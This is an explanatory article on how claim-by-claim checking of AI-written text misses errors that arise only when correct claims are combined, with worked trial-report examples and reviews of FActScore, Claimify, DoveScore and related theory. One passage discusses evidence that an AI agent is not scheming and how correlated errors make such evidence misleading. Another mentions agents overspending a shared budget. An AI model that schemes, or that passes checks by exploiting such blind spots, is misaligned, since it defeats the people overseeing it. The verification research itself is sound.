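# Catching errors that appear only when individually correct claims are combined

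## How correct claims can add up to an error

People who check the output of an AI system often split it into claims that they can test separately, and accept the output if every claim passes. This practice is called factored verification. It can fail even when every test is done correctly, because an output may be wrong in the way its claims fit together. An error in the combined output that no check of a single claim reveals is called an error of combination.

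Suppose a language model writes a report on a clinical trial, and the report contains four claims, each with a source:

- 120 people enrolled.
- 85 people completed the trial.
- 30 people dropped out.
- Everyone who enrolled either completed the trial or dropped out.

A checker looks up each claim and finds it in its source. But the four claims cannot all be true, because 85 and 30 make 115, which leaves five of the 120 participants unaccounted for. Removing any one claim removes the conflict. Without the enrolment figure, the trial could have had 115 participants. Without the completion figure, 90 people could have finished, and without the dropout figure, 35 could have left. Without the last claim, five people might still have been taking the drug when the counting stopped. A pairwise check, which compares claims two at a time, therefore misses the conflict, as does a check of any three.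 Finding it requires a whole-set check, which tests all the claims together.

Medicine has some safeguards against this error. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, includes a diagram of how participants moved through the trial, which puts the numbers side by side. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 21 checks for deciding whether to trust a trial. One concerns "unexplained inconsistencies in the numbers of participants", and another covers any other contradictions that the data imply. Software can also do some of this checking. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two language models each list the numerical statements in a paper, a program keeps only those on which both models agree, and fixed code then does the arithmetic, such as comparing a sum with its stated total. All of these checks depend on someone knowing beforehand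 which numbers belong in one sum, and for most text nobody has listed them.

### Truth and consistency

Claims are jointly consistent if they could all be true under one reading of their terms. Claims that are all true under one reading therefore cannot contradict each other, and a contradictory set must contain a false claim or claims that are true only under different readings. So "individually correct" has to mean "passed its own check". A claim can pass because its source has a misprint, or because the checker read a word differently from how the rest of the report uses it.

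Claims can be consistent and still be false. Someone who invented a trial could report that 115 people enrolled, 85 completed it and 30 dropped out, and the figures would add up. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the error.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses two ideas from the diagnosis of systems with too many constraints to locate the conflict. A minimal inconsistent set, which papers usually call a "minimal unsatisfiable subset", is a set of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one were removed. The four trial claims form one. If "the trial took place in Norway" is added, the five claims are still inconsistent, but not minimally so, because removing the Norway claim leaves the conflict in place. A repair is a set of claims to remove or change so that the rest are jointly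 consistent. The method looks for the repair that deletes the fewest claims, because it is meant for systems that gather dozens of passages, most of them useful, and that should not discard them all because of one conflict.

The trial report has four such repairs, each a single deletion, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one. More claims may help. Suppose the report adds that 55 people enrolled at a northern hospital, that 60 enrolled at a southern one, and that no other hospital took part. These three claims also conflict with the figure of 120. Deleting the enrolment figure is now the only single deletion that resolves both conflicts. That is some evidence against the figure, since two separate counts both come to 115. But perhaps both counts came from a database that had lost five records. In that case the smallest repair deletes the true enrolment figure and keeps false counts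 that agree with each other.

### Where the conflicts come from

In the simplest case, a false claim looks correct on its own. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A checker who only looked for the value somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. A checker who traced each number to the run that produced it could catch them one at a time. So whether a false claim leads to an error of combination depends partly on how well each claim is checked individually.

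Checking each claim more carefully helps less when the claims are true under different readings. Suppose that by March, 85 people had completed the trial, 25 had dropped out and 10 were still taking part, and that by June, 90 had completed it and 30 had dropped out. A report that combines the March completions with the June dropouts has a true source for both figures but leaves out five people, because the counts come from different dates. Similarly, a patient's weight may be 154 in one record and 70 in another because one clinic used pounds and the other kilograms. Stating the date or unit with each figure removes the conflict.

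When people share a name, correct claims about them may combine into an error without contradicting each other. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to another Dick Hanley, from American football. The dates are compatible, so even a check of the whole set of claims would pass them unless the judge (the person or model that gives the verdict) also checked whether both belonged to the same person. Chiang and Lee tested four open models, all now old, on 500 ambiguous names, which belonged to an average of 4.6 people each. The models tended to blend several people into one.

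True claims can also mislead by their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, made test texts by splitting plot summaries into events, shuffling the events, and having a language model retell them as if each followed from the one before. In their example, Mike is violent before the breakup and before Amy goes out with John. If the outing is placed first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

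Omission can mislead without any reordering. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public statements, describes a post with accurate figures for changes in US poverty. The post implies that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it, but gives too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. The trial report could mislead in a similar way if it gave the good results of the 85 people who finished but left out that most of the others quit because of side effects. Everything in it would be true and consistent, so a judge would need evidence from outside the report to find the omission.

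Actions can also conflict. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example in which two AI agents share a budget of 10. Each checks that spending 6 is within the limit, and together they spend 12. Each check was correct for the budget at the time, but neither covered the combined spending.

Probabilities are a slightly odd case, because a probability need not be false for something to be wrong with it. Suppose a report gives a drug a 70% chance of reducing pain, a 60% chance of improving sleep and a 20% chance of doing both. The chance of at least one benefit is then

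0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1,

which is more than certainty. Any two of the three figures could stand together. Probabilities are coherent when some single probability distribution could assign all of them, and no distribution could assign these three.

Probabilities can be coherent and still be combined wrongly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The ten papers together are very reassuring if their possible errors are independent, but if they all rest on the same assumption about how such agents work, they can all be wrong together. As an illustration, if each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong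 is one in ten billion. If the papers are wrong exactly when their shared assumption is false, that chance is one in ten. Each paper may be correct up to its stated uncertainty, and the error is in treating the papers as independent, a claim that perhaps nobody wrote down. Comparing the papers in pairs may not expose this error because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

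### Misleading text as a conflict

Unlike the claims in the trial report, those in a misleading combination do not contradict each other. But a checker can often turn the combination into an ordinary conflict by writing down what the text conveys. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence in which John "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had already made up his mind, both halves of the sentence are true but the impression is false. Once written out, the claim "John decided after the fight" contradicts the evidence as plainly as the four figures contradict each other. Yi similarly defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and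 the one the evidence warrants.

Chan and colleagues propose a procedure called claim expansion. A language model lists the further inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, and a logic-based checker tests each one against verified facts. The more inferences fail, the lower the original claim scores. An inference can fail without contradicting the facts. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs for France or some other European countries will rise by 10%. Readers take the second statement to mean that other countries might face a rise, which the known fact neither supports nor refutes. The checker must therefore test whether the evidence supports such an inference, not just whether the two are compatible.

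The procedure depends on the quality of the list of inferences, and Chan and colleagues concede that a model may produce irrelevant ones. Yi's results on this are moderately encouraging. Five recent models could often work out a reader's likely interpretation from a claim and a little context, but they had much more trouble identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) treat misleading wording as a limit on what logical checks can do. They warn that splitting text in a way that preserves its truth may still lose what the wording implied. In the 121 works they reviewed, they also found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into parts will preserve its truth.

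### Why checkers split the work

Judging a long text all at once has its own problems. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones, which makes the reasoning explicit and easier for people to supervise. Judging a small task requires less context. A failed check also shows where the error is, unlike a single verdict on a long report, and many checks can run in parallel. Separation can also improve the answers. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, which gives it less opportunity to rely on stray information in the original question.

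Some direct evidence suggests that surrounding text affects whether models catch contradictions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that language models reading full papers on microbes and cancer largely missed the contradictions that human readers had found. When the researchers isolated the relevant parts, GPT-5 found 12 of 13 contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better with whole papers. The larger caveat is that the researchers knew which passages to put together because human readers had already located the contradictions, whereas a checker starting from nothing would have to find those passages itself.

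Splitting a report into separate checks has drawbacks even when the claims combine without error. If each of twenty independent checks accepts a sound claim 99% of the time, together they accept a sound report only about 82% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that each check gets only part of the judge's effort. In its analysis, splitting works better than one overall check only if each small check has a sufficiently lower load than the whole, and it may have no advantage for a more expert judge. Bowkis and colleagues say more simply that splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole task. The trial report easily meets that condition, since one table is enough to confirm that 85 people completed the trial. Adding 85 and 30 is just as easy, but the four checks don't cover that sum unless somebody includes it.

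## How claim-by-claim checking works and what it misses

Many automatic claim checkers extract claims from a text, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, retrieve evidence about it, judge whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into one result. Each of these five steps discards information that would help find a conflict like the one in the trial report.

### The FActScore formula

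The design that many later pipelines adapt comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had three language models write biographies, broke each biography into short claims with one piece of information apiece, and counted how many of the claims Wikipedia supported:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A biography with 30 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 24, scores 80%. A model's score is its average across biographies, not counting those it declines to write. Min and colleagues checked claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict could not describe them accurately. Human annotators gave ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems from early 2023 are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure.

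The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. If the last assumption held, it would rule out many errors of combination. For example, the four trial figures could never all pass the check, as long as the claims used their words in the same sense as the source.

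The assumption that sources agree often fails in practice. Min and colleagues found a contradiction in Wikipedia while sorting through 30 of Perplexity's errors. A table listed one award for the film *Kick*, while the text of the same page mentioned several. Sources are even less likely to agree when a checker searches the whole web or compares a report with a dozen papers. Min and colleagues warn against using FActScore with sources that often conflict. They add that it may not suit human writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception", which includes most misleading combinations of correct claims.

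The formula also doesn't account for what a text leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England described how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. It still scored well because nearly everything in it was accurate.

### Extracting the claims

Extraction turns a text into a list of claims. FActScore only counts the items on the list, so their order doesn't affect the score, and any meaning the order carried is lost.

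Extraction can also drop connecting words. Chiang and Lee, whose study of merged biographies included the Dick Hanley example, imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, so the sentence gets full marks if the extractor lists only those two facts. A more careful extractor could list the causal link as a third claim, which a judge would reject. That works when the writer has written "because", but writers often put one event after another and let readers infer the cause, which leaves no connecting word for the extractor to copy.

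How finely to split the text is partly arbitrary. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York, which divides naturally into one claim for each state. An extractor could also produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Finer splitting makes each claim easier to look up but removes more of its context. If a report gave all the trial figures in one sentence, a judge who saw the whole sentence might notice the missing five.

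Metropolitansky and Larson also describe Claimify, an extraction method from Microsoft Research that gives a good idea of how pipelines had developed by 2025. It goes through an answer sentence by sentence, with some neighbouring sentences as context, and prompts a language model three times:

1. The model keeps what somebody could verify and removes the rest, such as opinions.
2. It looks for wording with more than one meaning, and decides whether readers would agree on the right one. If a sentence mentions progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, did both companies make progress in both fields, or did each work in one? The surrounding text may settle this. If it doesn't, Claimify drops the sentence.
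3. It splits what remains into claims and adds missing context in brackets, so that a later reader can tell what the model inferred from what the text stated.

The researchers ran Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With GPT-4o as the model, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the text, and Claimify correctly kept or left out about 88% of the pieces of information. Depending on the model, it dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as too ambiguous to interpret. Dropping them makes sense when checking single claims, since a claim with two meanings has no clear verdict. But an ambiguous sentence may be the source of a misleading impression when claims are combined, and no later step examines the dropped sentences.

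### Making each claim stand alone

A claim can change meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and reject it, even though the original sentence was true.

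Claim-by-claim checking can also make the opposite mistake, passing a claim on evidence about the wrong person. For example, a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect." A search then finds evidence that John Miller designs buildings, and the claim passes.

To measure how often lost context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model write a full version of each claim that included everything the context could add. They then retrieved evidence separately for the short and full versions and compared the verdicts. Claimify did best of the four methods they tested, with satisfactory results for about 80% of its claims. The failures included roughly 7% of claims where the short version passed but the full version did not, and a similar share where both passed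 but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one, as with the two Millers. So about one claim in seven passed on evidence that did not support what the text had said in context. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance in the searches rather than lost context, since a longer claim leads to a different query. Removing Claimify's second step, which resolves ambiguity, made no significant difference to this result.

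Missing dates are particularly hard to catch. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no phrase with two meanings, so Claimify may fail to flag it, even though the time period is essential. The report that combined March completions with June dropouts had the same problem, since "85 people completed the trial" seems complete even without a date.

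Even perfect rewriting would treat the claims separately. "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" both make sense alone, but only the paragraph shows that they are supposed to be about the same man.

### Retrieving evidence and judging

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds the FActScore pipeline with open models and keeps all three of its assumptions. The pipeline runs a new search for each claim, using the topic and the claim to find the five most relevant passages in Wikipedia. It then puts the passages into a prompt, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?" The verdict is whichever of those two words comes first in the model's answer.

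The judge therefore never sees the evidence for two claims together. In the trial report, a search on the enrolment claim might find a registry entry, while a search on the dropout claim might find a table in the published paper. If the registry also gave a different dropout figure, the judge of the dropout claim might never see it. People who see only one step of a long argument have much the same problem.

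Verdicts on individual claims are also less reliable than the overall scores suggest. Lage and Ostermann used one open model, Olmo, to extract claims and another, Gemma, to judge them. Across ten language models, their scores correlated at over 0.99 with the original FActScore results but were much lower. GPT-4's score, for example, fell from 73.1% to 50.1%. Such a measure can rank models well but still poorly estimate how much of a particular text is true.

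Min and colleagues found a related problem in their own automatic judges. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller judge based on Llama, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its scores were too high. The Llama judge made mistakes in both directions, and its averages were often closer to those of the human annotators. Their headline error rate of under 2% is the error in the average score, not the share of verdicts that were wrong.

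The usual tests of these judges seem to rely mostly on lookup. For *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on about 30,000 examples from nine datasets, and analysed the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the official label. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched or contradicted the claim. Combining several sentences was much less common, although one dataset of news summaries required it in about half of cases. Checking a claim in several steps was very rare, at no more than 0.9% of examples in any dataset. These figures may make the datasets look easier than they are, because the discarded fifth of examples, where the model and the label disagreed, could include many of the hard ones. But even the examples that require synthesis involve combining several pieces of evidence about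 one claim. They don't test whether a judge can tell if several claims fit together, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it would notice the conflict in the trial report.

Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When a document gave the boiling point of water as 212°F, this judge correctly accepted the claim that water boils at 100°C, but only after writing that 100°C equals 100°F. A specialised judge seven times its size rejected the claim. Both did little better than chance on mathematical claims. Much stronger models are now available, but they too can only compare figures that appear in the same prompt.

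### Combining the verdicts

An early example of the whole pipeline is Factored Verification, a system that Charlie George and Andreas Stuhlmüller built at Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for searching and summarising research. As they describe it in *Factored Verification* (2023), a language model splits a summary into claims and gives each a probability of being correct, given the source. The system multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole summary is correct, and reports a hallucination if the result is too low. (A hallucination here is any claim that the source does not support, even if it happens to be true.)

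Multiplying the claims' probabilities is stricter than averaging them. If each of the four trial claims has a 95% chance of being correct, the report as a whole gets about 81%. But the calculation assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently, and it gives 81% whether or not the figures add up. Any formula that uses only the four separate verdicts, such as their average or the lowest of them, has the same limitation, because the verdicts are the same in both cases.

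George and Stuhlmüller tested the system on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. With GPT-4, the system reached 76.2% accuracy, the best result at the time, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step about the whole summary did almost as well, at 75.5%. Separate checks helped the weaker ChatGPT much more in this comparison, raising accuracy from 61.2% to 71.2%. Having ChatGPT list and check all the claims in a single prompt gave only 63.3%, so most of the benefit came from using separate prompts. The test also favoured splitting summaries into claims, because each faulty summary contained a planted hallucination that could be found by comparing it with the document.

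Elicit's researchers then had models answer research questions by summarising eight abstracts at a time. They estimated 0.62 hallucinations in the average ChatGPT summary, 0.84 for GPT-4 and 1.55 for Claude 2. When the models revised their summaries using the criticisms of individual claims, the estimates fell to 0.49, 0.46 and 0.95. *Factored Verification*, Elicit's short account of the project on its website, reports that GPT-4's summaries had 37% more hallucinations after it criticised and revised them without separate checks. All these numbers are approximate. The researchers read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only two-thirds of the "unsupported" ones, so they scaled their estimates down accordingly.

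Some of the errors that *Factored Verification* caught were in how summaries combined findings. A summary might imply that two independent findings were linked, or cite two papers for something that only one of them supported. The method could catch these errors because, to save money, this part of the study treated whole sentences as claims and checked each one against all the abstracts it cited, so the check covered any link made within a sentence. One summary reported that immigration had shortened waiting times for outpatients, then added that policies affecting the population could thus influence healthcare costs. GPT-4 judged the addition unsupported by the abstract. If the summary had put the two findings in separate sentences and left readers to connect them, there would have been no unsupported sentence for GPT-4 to flag.

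### Merged biographies

Two studies have directly tested how much claim-by-claim scores miss. In the first, Chiang and Lee gave language models Wikipedia passages about people who shared a name and asked for a biography. The paragraph about Dick Hanley had a FActScore of 100%, though no real person matched its description. Another paragraph also scored 100%, though it began with John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in 1935, and then gave him a second man's school and a third man's physics degree.

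Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, uses the same formula but changes what counts as supported. It first groups the claims by the person they would seem to describe to someone reading only the paragraph. It then matches each group to the best-fitting Wikipedia page and checks every claim in the group against that page only. The Hanley paragraph reads as the life of one man, so its claims form a single group. The date of death fails if the best match is the swimmer, and the date of birth fails if it is the footballer. The Hemming paragraph's score drops from 100% to 71%.

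Human annotators applied both measures to 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns, which are averages per paragraph, show why the scores fell. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person in the passages. Llama almost always wrote what looked like a biography of one person, but combined facts about an average of 1.7 people. The correction also reversed the ranking of the two open models, Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims more accurate than Tulu's. A developer choosing between the two by FActScore would therefore have picked Llama, even though Tulu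 was better at keeping people separate.

Chiang and Lee also automated the measure, with GPT-3.5 grouping the claims. The automated version ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators but was too lenient. For Llama, it found a gap of 9 points between the two scores, where the annotators had found 16. D-FActScore restores the shared reference that ordinary extraction loses, but it still checks the claims in a group one by one. The grouping works because the researchers knew that identity was the problem and designed a step for it. They left false causal links, like the one about Mount Fuji, to future work.

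### Reordered events

The second study is about order. Zheng and colleagues, whose shuffled story about Amy, Mike and John appeared earlier, built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each faithful summary they made four shuffled ones, and they measured the amount of shuffling by counting pairs of events. If a summary has ten events, there are 45 pairs, and the share of pairs in the wrong order sets the difficulty:

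| Level | Share of pairs in the wrong order | Pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 36–40 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 25–29 |
| Hard | 30–40% | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 3–6 |

Heavy shuffling counts as easy because the result differs most from the original. The extreme level moves only a few events, but when people checked a sample of 50 summaries, they judged that the meaning had changed in 96% of the extreme versions. The events themselves were almost always intact.

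The study reports its results as AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a checker scores a randomly picked faithful summary higher than a randomly picked shuffled one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect checker has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini doing the extraction and judging, scored 50.45%, which is chance. It gave high scores to both faithful and shuffled summaries. This was almost inevitable because the formula ignores order. Using such a score as a training reward would therefore not penalize a model for telling true events in a misleading order. Checkers that split the text into sentences rather than smaller claims did slightly better, at up to 56.63%. Zheng and colleagues think the larger pieces helped.

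When GPT-4o-mini read the full source and the full summary and gave a single score, its AUC rose to 64.23%. It could then detect some of the reordering, but it would still score the shuffled summary higher in more than a third of comparisons. The sources averaged about 4,200 words, and finding a few misplaced events in a text that long was evidently hard for it.

GPT-4o-mini was the best model Zheng and colleagues tested for whole-text reading. The others were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the weakest did no better than guessing. Nobody seems to have published MontageLie results for newer or larger models, so 64% may not be the limit of what whole-text reading can do now. The nearest recent evidence is in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), where 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65%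 of the rumours put to them, although no single true post established any of those rumours.

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, DoveScore, keeps the separate checks and adds one for order. It sorts claims into events, which happen at some point in the story, and descriptions, which do not depend on order. After checking each claim against the source, it has a language model list the correct events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the summary. The order score is the share of pairs that come out the same way round in both lists. Then

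DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D

where E is the share of event claims that are correct, O is the order score, D is the share of descriptive claims that are correct, and w is the proportion of all claims that are events.

In their example, the source has Mike hitting Amy, then the breakup, then Amy going to the cinema with John. The altered text puts the cinema first and also mentions that Amy is beautiful. That makes three events and one description, so w is 3/4. All four claims are correct, so E and D are both 1. Of the three pairs of events, only the violence and the breakup are still in the right order, which makes O equal to 1/3. The score is

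3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5,

whereas FActScore would give the same text full marks.

The AUC scores at each level, all with GPT-4o-mini, were:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

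DoveScore did almost 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than simply reading the whole text, and at the extreme level it did slightly worse. Its practical advantage may be that it shows which events are out of place, which a single score for the whole text does not. Zheng and colleagues think the sorting step most needs work because the model must correctly order a whole list of events at once.

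DoveScore and D-FActScore each account for a different kind of relation between claims. The four trial claims would get full marks on DoveScore if each passed its own check and they appeared in the same order as in the source. They would also get full marks on D-FActScore if all four figures appeared on one page about the trial.

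## When small checks guarantee that the whole is consistent

No group size is large enough to find the conflict in every inconsistent set of claims. Groups of four are enough for the trial report, whose conflict appears only when all four claims are checked together, but other sets need larger groups. For some kinds of claim, though, a fixed group size is always enough, and for others a program can test the whole set almost as fast as it can read it.

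### Why no group size is always enough

Suppose a report on three hospitals contains these claims:

- Hospitals A and B gave the same dose.
- Hospitals B and C gave the same dose.
- Hospitals A and C gave different doses.

Suppose one check finds that A matches B, another that B matches C, and a third that A does not match C. Any two of these findings can be true together, but all three cannot, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Global Coherence* describes the same pattern in three AI agents who each reconcile their work with the other two. Every handoff can pass review even when the combined result is impossible.

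Checking triples would catch this conflict, but larger conflicts are easy to build, and He and colleagues describe a family of them. For example, with four hospitals and only three possible doses, six claims, one for each pair of hospitals, can state that the two gave different doses. The six claims cannot all be true, but any five can, because the two hospitals in the missing claim can share a dose.

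However large the groups of claims we check, a longer ring of claims can contain a conflict that no group reveals. Suppose N hospitals form a ring and each gave either a low or a high dose. For each pair of neighbours, one claim states whether they gave the same dose or different doses. If we follow the claims round the ring, the dose switches at every "different" claim. It must be back to its starting value when we return to the first hospital, so the N claims are jointly consistent exactly when the number of "different" claims is even.

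If you remove any one claim from a ring with an odd number, the remaining N − 1 claims can all be true, because the walk can start on one side of the gap and stop on the other without returning to its starting point. A checker that tested every group of 50 claims would therefore pass an inconsistent ring of 51. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) traces the idea to Grigori Tseitin's 1968 work on statements of logic that are hard to prove.

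A conflict that involves every claim can still be easy to find. For the ring, a program only has to count the "different" claims, which takes one pass. A judge who forms an overall impression has a harder task, because reversing any single claim reverses the correct verdict, however long the ring is. He et al. cite earlier research suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have trouble with functions like this, but they do not take it as proof that language models must fail as judges.

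Small checks can also find these conflicts if the checker records what each step implies. In the trial report, 120 people enrolled and everyone either completed or dropped out, so completions and dropouts must add up to 120. Since 85 people completed, 35 must have dropped out, which contradicts the reported 30. Each step uses at most two statements. The same method works on the ring, where merging neighbouring claims two at a time shrinks it until two statements contradict each other directly. Factored verification misses the conflict because each check passes on only a verdict, without the implied figure that the next check needs.

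Writing down small intermediate statements is not always enough. *Global Coherence* cites parity puzzles on densely connected networks, where these statements must involve more and more unknowns as the puzzle grows.

### Ranges and Helly's theorem

When several claims each confine the same quantity to a range, checking every pair is enough to establish whether all of them are consistent. Suppose a registry places the end of the trial between 1 and 20 March, a letter places it between 5 and 15 March, and a press release places it between 10 and 31 March. Every two of these ranges overlap. The press release's range starts last, on 10 March, and the letter's range ends first, on 15 March. Because these two ranges overlap, the latest start cannot fall after the earliest end, so any day from 10 to 15 March fits all three sources. The same reasoning holds for any number of ranges, because only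 the latest start and the earliest end matter.

The ranges must not have gaps. If one source places a visit on Monday or Tuesday, another on Tuesday or Wednesday, and a third on Monday or Wednesday, each pair of sources shares a day but no day fits all three.

Helly's theorem, discovered in 1913, extends the result to several quantities. Each quantity becomes a dimension, so a claim about two quantities limits them to a region of a plane. The theorem covers convex regions, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. If there are d quantities and every group of d + 1 claims can be true together, then the claims can all be true together.

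The extra claim is necessary because more dimensions give claims more ways to miss each other. On a line, ranges can only fail to have a common point if two of them are completely separate. In a plane, three lines can form a triangle, where each pair crosses at a corner but no point lies on all three. Fix the trial's enrolment at 120, and the remaining claims are three such lines:

- completions = 85
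- dropouts = 30
- completions + dropouts = 120

If enrolment is also unknown, there are three dimensions, and "enrolment = 120" becomes a fourth claim. Helly's theorem then guarantees that checking every group of four claims is enough to find any inconsistency. The conflict in the trial report involves four claims, the most that a minimal inconsistent set of such claims about three quantities can contain. Even if a report made a hundred more claims of this type about enrolment, completions and dropouts, any conflict among them would still show up in some group of four.

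The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of quantities grows, because the groups to check get larger. A report with 50 related figures might need groups of 51 claims, and by then it is simpler to have a program solve all the equations together. The theorem also allows fractions, so the claims that 115 people took part and that equal numbers completed and dropped out would pass, with 57.5 people in each group. The theorem does not apply to the three hospitals, because the doses that fit "A and C gave different doses" do not form a convex region.

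### Overlaps that form a tree

A different guarantee depends on which claims mention the same things. Suppose three documents each describe part of how a trial treated its patients:

| Clinic and dose | Dose and time of day | Time of day and clinic |
|---|---|---|
| North, low | low, morning | morning, South |
| South, high | high, evening | evening, North |

Any two of the three documents agree on what they share. For example, the two that mention doses both list low and high. But no patient can fit all three documents. A patient at North would get the low dose and so come in the morning, but all the morning patients are at South. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) gives the same example with zeros and ones.

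If the document on time and clinic is replaced with one on time and nurse, which lists Ito for the morning and Cruz for the evening, the three documents form a chain. Dose links one pair, and time of day links the next. A checker can start from any row and extend it, which gives (North, low, morning, Ito) and (South, high, evening, Cruz). A matching row is always available because each document agrees with its neighbour. In the cycle, the last document has to match both ends of the row built so far, and no pairwise check has covered both ends together.

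Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, proved that if the pattern of shared columns among tables is acyclic, tables that agree pairwise always fit into a single table with all the columns. If the pattern contains a cycle, some sets of tables with those columns agree pairwise but do not fit into a single table, although others still do.

"Acyclic" means that the tables can form a tree in which, for every column, all the tables with that column are connected. The chain passes. The cycle fails, because whichever table goes in the middle lacks the column that the outer two share. In lecture slides on the theorem, Jeffrey Ullman, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives a simple test that a program can run on any set of tables:

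1. Delete any column that appears in only one table.
2. Delete any table whose columns all appear in another table.
3. Repeat. If only one empty table is left, the pattern is acyclic.

In the chain, the clinic column appears in only one table, so the test removes it. That leaves a table with only a dose column, which the dose-and-time table also contains, so the test removes that table too. It removes the rest in the same way. In the cycle, the test can't remove anything, because every column appears in two tables and no table contains another.

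The theorem uses a stricter notion of agreement than "both could be true". Two tables agree only if every row in each has a match in the other. The trial report's pattern is acyclic, because one claim mentions all three quantities and each of the others mentions just one. Checking whether each pair of claims could both be true misses the conflict, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the claims don't agree in the stricter sense. As a table of all the possible figures, the claim that everyone either completed or dropped out includes rows for enrolments of 119 and 121. These have no match in the claim that 120 people enrolled. Deleting every row without 120 enrolments, then those without 85 completions, then those without 30 dropouts, leaves no rows. The pairwise steps find the conflict as long as each one starts with the rows left by the one before.

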